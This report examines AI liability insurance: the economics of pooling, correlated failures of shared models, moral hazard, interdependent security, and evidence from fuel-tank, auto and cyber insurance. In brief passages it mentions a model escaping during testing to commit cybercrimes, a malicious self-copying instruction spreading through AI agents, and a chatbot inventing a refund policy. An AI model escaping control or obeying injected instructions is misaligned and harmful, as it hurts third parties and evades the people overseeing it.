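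| Pool of 1,000 deployers | Expected claims per member | Standard deviation of total claims | Funds required | Premium per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary losses only | $20,000 | $4.4 million | $32 million | $21,000 |
| With one shared provider | $30,000 | $100 million | $1,020 million | $103,000 |
| With three independent providers | $30,000 | $58 million | $357 million | $54,000 |
| With one shared provider, but the pool pays at most $100 million for its failure | $21,000 | $11 million | $120 million | $28,000 |

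Insurers call the part of a premium above expected claims a loading. For ordinary losses, the loading is less than $1,000 per member, because good and bad luck nearly cancel out across members. When members share one provider, it is about $73,000, most of which pays for capital that will go unused in 99 years out of 100. A deployer that could survive losing $1 million might sensibly bear the risk itself rather than pay that much.

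The table also suggests what an insurer can do to make cover affordable:

- It can limit its exposure to each provider. Moving from one provider to three cuts the premium by almost half. The insurer must know which model each customer uses, including models inside software that the customer bought from somebody else.
- It can exclude provider failures. The premium goes back to $21,000, but each deployer keeps its 1% chance of losing $1 million.
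- It can set a sublimit, a lower cap on what it pays for one kind of event. With a sublimit of $100 million, each member recovers a tenth of its loss if the shared model fails.

Leung and colleagues expect insurers to try sublimits and exclusions of this kind well before any government programme appears. Both reduce what the insurer owes and leave deployers to bear the rest of the loss.

The required funds also depend on an arbitrary choice of how bad a year the pool must prepare for. The rule in the example excludes anything rarer than once in 200 years. If all three providers failed together once in 400 years, the rule would still require only about $360 million, and the pool would meet its legal requirement but be unable to pay for that event.

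Experience with natural disasters suggests that the 8% in the example is not too pessimistic. *The market for catastrophe risk* found that reinsurance premiums for hurricanes and other disasters were high relative to expected losses. Insurers bought relatively little reinsurance against the largest events, where in theory it is most valuable. The study considered eight possible explanations and favoured restrictions on the supply of capital.

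An insurer can also combine AI with unrelated risks such as storms, so that the same capital supports both. A large reinsurer could manage a $1 billion loss. But Ibragimov, Walden and Jaffee, in *Equilibrium with Monoline and Multiline Structures*, modelled a competitive market in which capital is costly to hold, and found that insurers covering a single kind of risk would serve markets where the risks are few or correlated. Separating AI from other risks prevents an AI failure from leaving homeowners with unpaid storm claims, but each AI insurer then needs more capital of its own. The separation is not complete in practice, since Munich Re covers both AI and natural disasters.

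### The no-pooling trap

Insurers may fail to share a risk even when they have enough capital between them to do so. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) models a market in which insurers may decline to offer catastrophe cover or to take part in reinsurance, although full sharing would be possible if they all joined. This trap can arise if losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability.

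A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if extreme losses are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds some large amount x is proportional to x^(−a), where a smaller a means a heavier tail. If two insurers share two independent losses equally, each pays more than x mainly when one of the losses exceeds 2x. This happens with about 2^(1−a) times the probability that a single loss exceeds x. With a = 2, sharing halves each insurer's chance of paying more than x. With a = 1 it makes no difference, and with a = 0.5 it raises the chance by 41%.

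Real losses cannot grow without limit, so sharing helps once enough insurers take part. Suppose each insurer has $100 million of capital and covers a separate risk with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss:

| Insurers sharing equally | What each pays for one loss | Yearly chance that each is ruined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | $500 million | 2% |
| 5 | $200 million | 4.9% |
| 25 | $40 million | 0.2% |

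Sharing losses with one other insurer doubles the chance of ruin, because half of either loss is enough to bankrupt both. If 25 insurers share losses, at least three losses must occur in the same year to ruin them. All 25 would be safer together, but none has a reason to be among the first few to join.

Limited liability matters because an insurer's owners cannot lose more than their capital. A $500 million bill is no better for them than a $1 billion one, since either would wipe out that capital. If they had to pay in full, cautious owners would prefer smaller, more frequent losses to rare, enormous ones, and sharing losses with even one other insurer would make sense.

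Ibragimov and colleagues conclude that a central agency may be needed to coordinate the insurers. In the example, it could get all 25 to commit at the same time, and it might not have to supply money. But this works only because the 25 risks are separate. If all of them depended on one model, its failure would cost $25 billion and each insurer would owe $1 billion, whether or not they had pooled their risks. The trap is therefore a reason to coordinate cover for large, separate AI losses. A failure that hits everyone needs capital from outside the pool, such as catastrophe bonds or state cover.

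It is uncertain whether AI losses are heavy-tailed. Trout and colleagues warn that they could become so if nobody controls the most extreme risks. A single loss could then exceed everything else an insurer covers, and each new policy would add more catastrophe risk than its premium could cover. They report that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by around 80% over the two years. Over a similar period, the most serious cases changed from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths.

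A pool can need more capital when losses are rarer but larger, even if the expected total stays the same. If each of the 1,000 deployers had a 0.2% chance of losing $10 million instead of a 2% chance of losing $1 million, the pool's expected loss would still be $20 million. But the standard deviation of the pool's total loss would rise from $4.4 million to about $14 million, even with no correlation between deployers' losses.

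Neither trend is firmly established. Trout and colleagues say the incident data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions. A few striking lawsuits are also not enough to estimate the whole distribution of losses. They are better evidence that individual AI losses can be large than that the losses meet the mathematical condition for a trap.

### Which AI risks are insurable

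Insurers have long used a checklist to decide whether they can cover a new risk. In 1982 Berliner set out eight criteria, which Leung and colleagues condense into six. They judge that ordinary hallucination, in which a model invents an answer, meets all six. The failure of a widely used model does not:

- **Losses must happen by chance.** They do, since no customer chooses when the model fails.
- **Insurers must be able to estimate how likely and how large losses are.** This is only partly possible. Providers publish reports on past failures, but there are few to learn from.
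- **Losses must be independent.** They are not, because every customer of the failed model is affected at once.
- **The largest possible loss must have a limit.** It has no clear one, as the number of customers is large and growing.
- **The premium must be acceptable to both sides.** A price that covered the largest correlated loss would be more than customers would pay.
- **The insured party must not cause the loss on purpose or become careless.** Leung and colleagues consider this largely satisfied, because customers do not control the provider.

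Two of these judgments seem too simple. An insurer can always limit its own loss by capping what it pays, as in the pool with a $100 million sublimit, so only full cover fails the test. Deployers do not control their provider, but they choose it and decide whether to keep a backup. Full cover for provider failures would give them less reason to pay for a backup.

Leung and colleagues add that model failures are harder to insure than other correlated losses such as hurricanes. A hurricane comes from outside the insured companies and has a measurable strength, so a reinsurance contract can specify when it pays. A model update that makes answers worse has no obvious scale of severity.

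Hallucinations also cannot always be classified as independent losses, because a refund invented by an AI system is an independent loss only if the error is specific to one deployment and does not come from an update to a shared model.

Martin Eling reaches similar conclusions in *Understanding AI risk*, the 2026 study whose incident counts Homeland Security News Wire reported. He thinks insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited costs, some liability claims, and cyber incidents that involve AI if they design policies carefully. He considers it much harder to insure failures that affect many organisations at once, losses with unclear responsibility, and extreme scenarios with little historical data. He recommends narrow cover, conservative limits, and prices based on scenarios rather than past claims alone.

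Unclear responsibility may be the most common of these obstacles. In a database kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, Eling found accountability problems in 95.5% of incidents and transparency problems in 82.1%. Those labels cover more than legal disputes, so an incident with one of them would not necessarily be hard to insure. But the figures suggest that clearer liability rules, which Eling also wants, could make more AI losses insurable without any change in the technology.

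In the same database, the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. This is a reason for insurers to ask about oversight, as Eling recommends, but it does not prove that oversight prevents the harm, because companies may use unsupervised systems for different and more dangerous tasks.

### Spreading a loss and preventing it

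The 1,000 deployers with one shared provider would lose an average of $30 million a year with or without a pool, and a pool adds the cost of capital and administration. Pooling can prevent some further harm, since a deployer that receives $1 million after a failure may avoid bankruptcy and be able to pay its customers. But the payment does not make the model less likely to fail. Halving the chance of failure would save $5 million a year, whoever pays for the losses.

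A pool can spread its members among providers by admitting equal numbers of customers from each. This protects the pool's finances, but the deployers it turns away still depend on the same models, so a failure does as much damage as before. If the pool instead persuades members to change provider or maintain a working backup, it can make the largest failures smaller. To make failures rarer, it would have to influence how carefully deployers and model providers test, update and supervise their systems.

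## Incentives to take care, alone and in a pool

Each of the 1,000 deployers in the earlier example has a 2% chance every year of losing $1 million. Suppose one of them could halve its chance of a loss by paying someone $8,000 a year to check what its chatbot promises. The check would prevent an average of $10,000 in losses a year, so it is worth its cost. Whether the deployer pays for it depends on who would keep the saving.

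### Four ways to carry the same loss

An uninsured deployer keeps the whole saving. It spends $8,000 to save $10,000, as long as it could really have paid the $1 million.

A deployer with an ordinary policy and a $100,000 deductible saves only $1,000 a year, and its insurer keeps the other $9,000. The insurer could return some of this as a lower premium, but only if it can find out whether the deployer does the checking. Otherwise the deployer has no reason to spend the $8,000.

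In a mutual that shares losses equally, the incentive almost disappears. If the n members have losses x₁ to xₙ, each member pays:

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

In a mutual whose n members share losses equally, an extra dollar of loss at one member raises that member's payment by only 1/n of a dollar. With 1,000 members, a deployer that loses $1 million bears $1,000 of it, and the $8,000 check saves that deployer only $10 a year. If every member paid for a check, each member's share of the losses would fall from $20,000 to $10,000, leaving each $2,000 better off after paying for the check. But no member gains by paying for a check alone. In a mutual of ten, each member would bear a tenth of its own loss, but the mutual would spread the risk less well.

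A mutual can restore the incentive if it bases premiums on risk and can inspect and expel members. Once it confirms that a member checks its chatbot, it can reduce that member's premium by $10,000. The member then has the same reason to take care as an uninsured firm, but no longer risks losing $1 million at once. The threat of expulsion gives members a reason to take precautions that the mutual can observe but does not know how to price. In this example, inspection is worthwhile only if it costs less than $2,000 per member, which may be hard to achieve for small deployers.

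| Position of the firm | Part of its own loss it bears | What the check saves it each year | Harms it has little reason to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | All of it, up to what it can pay | $10,000 | Damage it could not pay for, and damage to others who cannot claim |
| Insured by one of many competing insurers | The deductible and anything above the limit | $1,000, plus any discount | Losses its insurer pays, and losses it passes to other insurers' customers |
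| Member of a mutual with equal shares | 1/n | $10 | Most losses within the mutual, including its own, and damage to outsiders who cannot claim |
| Member of a mutual that sets risk-rated premiums, inspects and can expel | Its expected loss, through the premium | Up to $10,000 | Damage to outsiders who cannot claim |

Real institutions fall between these positions. For example, if the equal-sharing mutual also had a $100,000 deductible, the check would save a member about $1,000 a year, as it would under an ordinary policy.

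### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Suppose a judgment-proof deployer has $2 million of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of damage. The expected damage is $200,000 a year, but the firm's own expected cost is only $20,000, or 1% of its assets. A precaution that costs $30,000 and halves the chance of an accident would prevent $100,000 of damage a year. It would save the firm only $10,000, so the firm would not pay for it.

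Insurance could correct this if it covered the full $20 million at a risk-rated premium. The premium would fall from about $200,000 to about $100,000 if the firm took the precaution. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that such premiums bring the expected losses forward and spread them over time. But the firm would not choose to pay $200,000 to avoid an expected cost of $20,000, so this works only if the law or a customer requires the insurance. The insurer must also have enough capital to pay the claim, or it too will be judgment-proof.

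Trout reviews two complications that economists have found. Beard showed that precautions can be cheap for a firm close to insolvency, because it pays for them with money that would otherwise go to the people who sue it. This matters less when accidents are rare. Evans and Gilpatric pointed out that owners also lose future profits if their company fails. A company may take more care than society needs if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, but less care than its limited assets alone would predict if the main threat is weak profits. An AI start-up with a few months of cash left is probably in the second position.

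### When failures pass between firms

A firm may also ignore the damage its failures do to other firms. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this with airlines that decide whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag from another airline, as happened to Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988.

The same model can describe two deployers whose AI agents do business with each other. A serious failure costs either firm 100. A careless firm has a 20% chance of a direct failure and a 10% chance of passing a failure on to its partner. A precaution removes both dangers but does not protect a firm from a careless partner. The model assumes that a firm can suffer the loss only once.

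If both firms are careless, each has an expected loss of 20 from its own system. Its partner adds 8 rather than 10, because a failure from the partner does further damage only in the 80% of cases where the firm has not already failed. If the precaution costs c, each firm's expected total cost is:

| | Partner is careful | Partner is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | c | c + 10 |
| Firm is careless | 20 | 28 |

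The precaution is therefore worth 20 to a firm with a careful partner but only 18 to a firm with a careless one, because the careless partner may cause the loss anyway. If both firms adopt it, each saves 28.

Suppose the precaution costs 19. A firm will adopt it if its partner does, because it then saves the firm 20, but not if its partner is careless, because it then saves only 18. There are two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither firm can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one, both firms are careful and each pays 19. In the other, both are careless and each expects to lose 28. The firms mainly need reassurance that the other will be careful, and a fine of just over 1 for carelessness would be enough to move them to the better outcome. In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther used a more general version of the model to work out the smallest group of firms whose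 change of behaviour would lead all the others to follow, which in this example is a single firm.

If the precaution costs 24, assuring each firm that the other will take it does not work. A firm's own precaution saves it at most 20 whatever the other does, so neither will adopt it. Yet both would be better off paying 24 each than expecting to lose 28 each. An insurer that covers only one of the firms could offer it a discount of no more than 18 while the other was careless, so that firm would still refuse. A pool that covers both would require both to take the precaution. Its expected claims would fall from 56 to zero, at a total cost to the firms of 48, and it could reduce each premium by up to 28.

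This example assumes that each insurer pays its own customer's losses, whoever caused them. If a careless firm had to compensate its partner, the precaution would save it 20 in its own losses and 8 to 10 in damages, so it would spend 24 on the precaution even without a pool. Kunreuther and Heal doubt that courts can enforce such compensation cheaply. After the Lockerbie bombing, experts needed many months to establish which bag had caused the crash and where it came from. Tracing a bad decision through several companies' AI agents could also be difficult.

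The result at a cost of 19 is less robust than the result at 24. If a second failure did another 100 of damage, the precaution would be worth 20 whatever the partner did. At a cost of 19, only the careful equilibrium would then remain. At 24, neither firm would take the precaution alone, but the pool would have a stronger reason to insist on it, because joint adoption would save each firm 30.

A precaution can lose much of its value as the number of careless partners grows if one failure can spread widely, as a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. If each of a deployer's k careless partners has a separate 10% chance of passing on a failure, a precaution worth 20 with no careless partners is worth 20 × 0.9^k. That is 18 with one partner, 7 with ten and 2.4 with twenty. In the airline version, the value stays at about 18 as airlines are added. A bomb can destroy only one plane,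 so each additional airline makes the others less likely to receive a particular bag.

AI deployers could face either situation. A mistaken order from a purchasing agent may reach only one supplier, but a malicious instruction that copies itself could spread through every agent that reads it. A pool would help most against instructions that spread, but only if most of the connected firms had joined. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse bags transferred from airlines that don't. A deployers' pool could similarly forbid its members' agents to deal with agents that nobody had inspected, which would give outsiders a reason to join.

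The two-firm model describes a cascade, in which each firm can protect its partner. When a shared model fails, one deployer's care doesn't protect another, but a pool could still pay for work that no member would pay for alone. Suppose the 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million to their provider's failure, and that $100,000 of extra testing each year would reduce this chance by a tenth. The testing would save each deployer $1,000 a year on average, far less than it costs, but the total saving would be $1 million. A pool could pay for it with $100 from each member, if the provider agreed to the tests and acted on the results.

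### What cyber-insurance theory predicts

Economists have also studied these incentives in computer networks. Lelarge and Bolot argue in *Economic Incentives to Increase Security in the Internet* that companies and individuals invest too little in security because they ignore the benefits to others. Whether insurance would correct this depends on what insurers can observe and how they compete.

*Cyber Insurance as an Incentive for Internet Security* (Bolot and Lelarge, 2008) reports the most favourable results. It adds insurance to Kunreuther and Heal's model and extends the model to larger networks. In this extended model, insurance strongly encourages investment in security if users who do not invest pay higher premiums. It can push enough users to invest that the rest follow. Without the higher premiums, the model reproduces an earlier finding that interdependent risks weaken firms' incentives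 both to invest in security and to buy insurance.

*Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security*, by Shetty and others, models competing insurers whose customers each assume they cannot change the network's security. If the insurers cannot observe how careful a customer is, in most cases no insurance market exists. Where one exists, policies cover only a small part of the damage, and the network is less secure than it would be without insurance.

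The researchers then assumed that insurers could observe each customer's security perfectly and enforce any standard at no cost. Policies now covered all of the damage and customers were better off, but in most cases the network still became less secure, so better inspection is not always enough to improve security.

Insurance can replace a precaution that a firm would otherwise take. Suppose a cautious firm has wealth of 100 and a 20% chance of losing 75, and values wealth by its square root, a common way to model dislike of risk. Without insurance, its average satisfaction is 0.2 × √25 + 0.8 × √100 = 9, the same as if it had 81 for certain. It would therefore pay up to 19 to remove the risk, so it would be willing to pay 17 for a precaution that prevents the loss. But if competing insurers offer full cover at a fair premium of 15, equal to its expected loss, the firm will buy the insurance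 instead.

The firm is sensible to skip the precaution for its own purposes, because the precaution costs 17 and prevents an expected loss to the firm of only 15. But if each failure also costs other firms 20, the precaution prevents a further expected loss of 4 to them, and its total benefit of 19 exceeds its cost. The firm's insurer would have no reason to require the precaution, even though it could check perfectly whether the firm had taken it, because other insurers would pay for the damage to their own customers.

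A pool that covered all the affected firms would require the precaution. Bolot and Lelarge cite Hofmann's finding that customers invest more in security under a compulsory monopoly insurer than under competing insurers. The monopoly may bring investment closer to the socially desirable level if it charges careless customers more. In *Designing Cyber Insurance Policies*, Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu likewise start from the finding that insurance makes networks less secure when it is neither compulsory nor regulated. They propose that insurers assess a customer's security before offering a contract.

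These models indicate the direction of each incentive but not its strength. For AI, their most useful implication is that several rival pools might work little better than several rival insurers, because each pool would ignore the failures that its members passed to members of other pools.

### When insurance reduces harm

Trout explains more generally when insurance makes accidents rarer or smaller. Insurance has what he calls a net regulatory effect if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. Suppose a company should spend $100,000 a year on safety but spends only $60,000. Once insured, it worries less and cuts its spending to $45,000. If the insurer's requirements then raise spending to $80,000, the company spends $20,000 more than it did without insurance. If they raise it only to $55,000, the company would have been safer without insurance.

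Insurance can improve on a company's own decisions only if something has already distorted them. Besides judgment-proofness, Trout identifies several distortions among the companies that build the most advanced AI models:

- **Competition.** Safety research costs money at the start and rivals can copy the results. A company in a race for market share may earn more from other kinds of research.
- **Shared reputation.** One company's disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, and the company would bear only part of that cost.
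- **Expected rescue.** A company may take more risk if it thinks the government will bail it out or compensate its victims.
- **Psychology.** People tend to neglect rare disasters, and founders of start-ups tend to be overconfident. The company that releases a powerful system first may be the one that most underestimates its dangers.

An insurer can help with the first two because it may be able to fund research for the whole industry. It can help with psychology because its own money is at stake and its business involves thinking about rare losses.

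Trout expects the greatest benefit for rare accidents that cost more than $100 million and harm third parties. Customers can punish an unsafe company by leaving, which gives it some reason to take care even without liability, but third parties usually have no such leverage. His example of harm to third parties is a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes, a scenario that resembles the break-in at Hugging Face the following year. By contrast, if a company buys a coding agent that introduces a bug and shuts down the buyer's systems, the victim is a customer.

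Whether insurers achieve this benefit depends on how hard they try. Inspecting one company with a huge policy costs less than inspecting thousands with small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million receive a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Insurers can learn about small, frequent losses from their claims, and often prefer to wait for that data. They cannot wait for a loss that might bankrupt them, so they must study the danger in advance or refuse to cover it.

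Trout favours a specialised mutual insurer for catastrophic risks from AI. Its members would own it, so they would benefit from every loss it prevented at a reasonable cost. They could lend it engineers who understood the technology, and put pressure on members whose carelessness endangered the others. If it were the only insurer for these risks, it would have no competitors to copy its safety research or take customers it had made safer. Trout doubts that such a mutual would form by itself, and proposes a law requiring a few leading developers to carry this insurance.

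The argument applies better to model providers than to deployers. A few providers could join one mutual with very large policies, and they control the models whose failure would affect everyone else. Most deployers would have small policies, and their most likely victims are their own customers, as in Air Canada's case. Trout expects insurance to have less effect under each of these conditions. The case for a deployers' pool is stronger where failures spread to other companies, but inspecting so many members would be expensive.

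Trout's article gives his affiliation as AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but states that the company did not fund the research. He also wrote an opinion article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, with two of AIUC's leaders, Dattani and Kvist. It argues that insurers profit both from wider use of AI and from careful management of its risks. AIUC would probably benefit from compulsory insurance, but a mutual owned by AI developers could as easily become its competitor as its customer. The academic article is more critical of insurers than the opinion article and discusses many of the ways they fail.

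### Where the incentives go wrong

Liability insurance gives companies a reason to prevent harm only if someone could make them pay for it. Trout accepts that it works poorly for harms that are widely spread, appear years later or have no clear cause. For example, every employer's AI might reject the same job applicant, as in Kim and colleagues' simulation. The applicant might never learn why and might have nobody to sue. Even a mutual that inspected its members carefully would save no money by preventing such harm.

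A mutual might lobby against new kinds of liability, because they would raise its members' premiums. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people offset the influence of insurers' lawyers, and that courts in many places award more when the defendant is insured. He also cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found little sign of strong influence by insurers. This is only partly reassuring, because a mutual owned by the largest AI companies could have much more political influence than an ordinary insurer.

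An insurer can also reduce what it pays in claims without reducing harm. Suppose a pool expects to pay $20 million a year, and a $1.8 million safety programme would prevent a tenth of the failures. The programme would save $2 million, so it is worth buying. But if the pool first spends $1 million on lawyers who reduce its payments by a fifth, it will expect to pay only $16 million. The safety programme would then save $1.6 million, less than it costs, although it would prevent just as many failures.

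Trout regards this as the most serious way that regulation by insurance can fail. He cites Schwarcz and Wolff, who found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who help companies hide damaging information. This would be especially harmful in a pool, where members need to learn from one another's failures. Trout recommends strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, because this leaves lawyers less to argue about. A mutual does not solve the problem by itself, since its members save the same amount whether they reduce payouts through safer systems or better lawyers.

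Competing insurers may charge too little in order to win customers. Trout adds that a new market gives them another reason, because the insurer with the most customers collects the most data on losses. Underpricing could go unnoticed for years if the main danger is a rare failure of a shared model. A mutual that is the only insurer doesn't have to compete for customers, but its members own it and may press for low premiums. Trout therefore wants any such insurer to have a high rating for financial strength.

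Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers will struggle to price the risk of individual AI companies. Trout largely agrees, but points out that insurers can still refuse cover to a company that lacks a particular safeguard. They can also base premiums on the size of a company's operations and the industry it serves. Such premiums would discourage companies from deploying risky systems too widely, but would not reward them for making those systems safer.

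A mutual could also use its powers against its members' rivals. It might demand a $500,000 audit that a large company could easily afford but a new competitor could not. If the law or major customers required insurance, refusing to admit a company could put it out of business. The airline association that Kunreuther and Heal describe would similarly pressure careless airlines by cutting them off from its members.

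The members could also agree to keep standards low. Under negligence law, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, which courts often judge by industry practice. Trout warns that a monopoly insurer might oppose a safer practice at one company because the others would look careless by comparison. Strict liability would remove this motive, but it would not stop the members from excluding a competitor. Trout argues that insurers do not care which of their customers gains market share, which is true of an insurer owned by outside investors, but a mutual is owned by the competing companies.

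## Whether insurers' oversight has reduced losses

An insurer or a pool can make its members safer only if it finds out what precautions they take and acts on what it learns. Insurers call this loss control, a term that covers everything they do to prevent or limit losses.

### The tools of loss control

A retailer that wants cover for a chatbot that answers refund questions first fills in an application, which might ask what the chatbot may promise and who checks its answers. The insurer may then inspect the system. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to landfills to examine how the operator built the site and disposes of waste. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue describe most of these tools in a Cato Institute article condensed from their 2012 paper *Outsourcing Regulation*.

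An insurer that is willing to cover a retailer can set conditions, such as requiring an employee to approve any refund above $500. It can also leave the choice to the retailer and charge a lower premium if an employee approves these refunds. The retailer will take the discount if the approvals cost less than the discount saves. Many insurers also raise the premium after a claim, which they call experience rating.

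Once the retailer has paid its premium, the insurer keeps the money it saves by preventing losses, so it has a reason to keep monitoring. It might test the chatbot every month or advise the retailer on fixing it. After a loss, an adjuster investigates what happened and how much the insurer owes. Most policies also require the policyholder to limit the damage, which here could mean switching off the chatbot.

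If the investigation reveals that the retailer lied on its application, the insurer may refuse to pay. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that checking the applications of the few customers who claim is much cheaper than checking everyone's. The threat of not being paid still gives every customer a reason to answer truthfully.

Measuring whether these tools reduce losses is difficult because careful and careless firms may choose different insurance. Wheelock and Wilson found that banks in a Kansas deposit insurance scheme were more likely to fail than banks outside it. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) explains that either moral hazard or adverse selection could account for this.

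### Underground fuel tanks

Yin and colleagues studied a case in which firms had little chance to sort themselves this way. Steel fuel tanks under petrol stations rust and can leak fuel into drinking water. US federal rules from 1988 require tank owners to show they can pay at least $1 million for a leak, through private insurance or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds in 1988 or 1989. Such funds typically charged owners about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and got most of their money from a fuel tax. Private insurance cost more, so nearly every owner used the fund.

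By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

Private premiums depended heavily on a tank's age and construction. Zurich, a large insurer, charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year early would have saved about $3,300 in premiums, more than the roughly $2,700 cost of paying for the work sooner. An owner in a state fund would have borne the same cost without saving anything on coverage.

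The researchers compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change, using records of about 236,000 tanks. The rates below cover all sites that had a working tank at any time after 1986, including those that later closed.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
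| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal standards required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

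About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open, and the rest from stations that closed. Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but those it lost had leaked more. If AI insurance worked similarly, some of the benefit would come from deployers giving up their riskiest systems instead of improving them.

Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. That probably does not explain the whole result, because its leak rate fell below Illinois's in most years after the change. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden more leaks, although the penalty for not reporting one was $11,000 a day and buyers usually test a site before buying it. The study's main weakness is that it covers only one state that switched. The researchers wanted others to repeat it in the nine states that later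 closed their funds.

The state funds resembled a mutual that shares losses equally, except that drivers paid most of the cost. The funds also had safety conditions, but administrators seldom enforced them. William Foskett, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told the researchers that owners and state legislators saw cleanup money as an entitlement, and that refusing to pay could leave the pollution in the ground. A deployers' pool would face a similar dilemma if it could punish a careless member only by leaving that member's customers without compensation.

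Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance might work better than fines for small stations, partly because these stations may be unable to pay the fines. They add that firms also ignore rules on how to manage the risk.

### Monitored drivers

Car insurers can observe their customers more closely. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied data from 2012 to 2016 on more than a million customers of a large US insurer. The insurer tracked volunteers' driving for a short period in return for a possible discount on later premiums. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, so a simple comparison with other customers would have exaggerated the effect of tracking. But the volunteers also drove more safely while they were tracked, making 30% fewer claims than afterwards, according to NBER's summary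 of the research, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*.

The result is good evidence that monitoring can change behaviour, but the improvement did not fully last once the monitoring stopped. An insurer that audits a deployer once a year might likewise see the company when it is being most careful. The study also provides little evidence about people who refused tracking, who may include the drivers who most needed to improve.

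### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI, since it also covers complicated software that changes quickly. It developed after a 2002 California law required companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Many of those people sued, and insurers began to cover the legal costs. Policies later expanded to other risks, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

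The US government hoped that insurers would make computer systems safer, and in 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to help the cyber insurance market grow. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes the reasoning. Insurers would learn from their claims which precautions worked and offer discounts for them, as they do for sprinklers in buildings. They could also update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator.

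Insurers sent customers long questionnaires about encryption, software updates and plans for responding to an attack. Some required multi-factor authentication, in which users must give a second proof of identity besides a password. But a company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts.

Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers could not reliably tell good security from bad, so most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A customer that improved its security would therefore pay about the same as before. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), also by Schwarcz and Wolff, adds that brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep their checks light. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor.

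Insurers did not expect the sudden rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, which showed how little they understood the risk. They responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. This helped them cover claims but did not by itself make anyone harder to attack.

According to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, insurers' methods then improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the large cloud companies, instead of relying only on annual questionnaires. They also broadly agree on some requirements, such as multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which monitors individual computers for signs of attack. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require common safeguards, but say that many still depend on questionnaires and often lack good evidence about which safeguards work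 best.

Trout notes that cyber insurers now keep their loss ratios, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, well under control. An insurer that collects $100 million and pays out $70 million has a loss ratio of 70%. If it then doubles its prices and pays the same claims, the ratio falls to 35%, although its customers have suffered just as much damage. Controlled loss ratios therefore show that cyber insurance can be profitable, which is all Trout claims, but not that it prevents attacks.

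The opinion article *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI website, claims that insurers reduce premiums for good security and that their requirements have improved protection across the industry. It gives no data for either claim, and the first contradicts what Schwarcz and Wolff say about most insurers. Their account is more detailed and explains why discounts would be hard to set. But they do not compare attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones, so their conclusion that insurance did little for security is also a judgement rather than a measurement.

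The evidence is poor partly because insurers' lawyers, to protect customers from lawsuits, may discourage keeping records of which safeguards were missing. Trout, who is generally more optimistic, reports that some of these lawyers stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked.

### Why the model may not work for AI

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same problems. Companies have little reason to publicise their AI failures, so the known cases are probably few and unrepresentative. Insurers may also be unable to tell that AI was involved, for example when an attacker uses a language model to write malicious software and the victim sees only the software.

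It is also less clear what insurers should require. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems. Requiring access controls is sensible, but the 97% figure alone does not show that they prevent breaches, because the other companies may have lacked them just as often. An insurer needs to know about the safeguards of customers without losses as well as those with losses.

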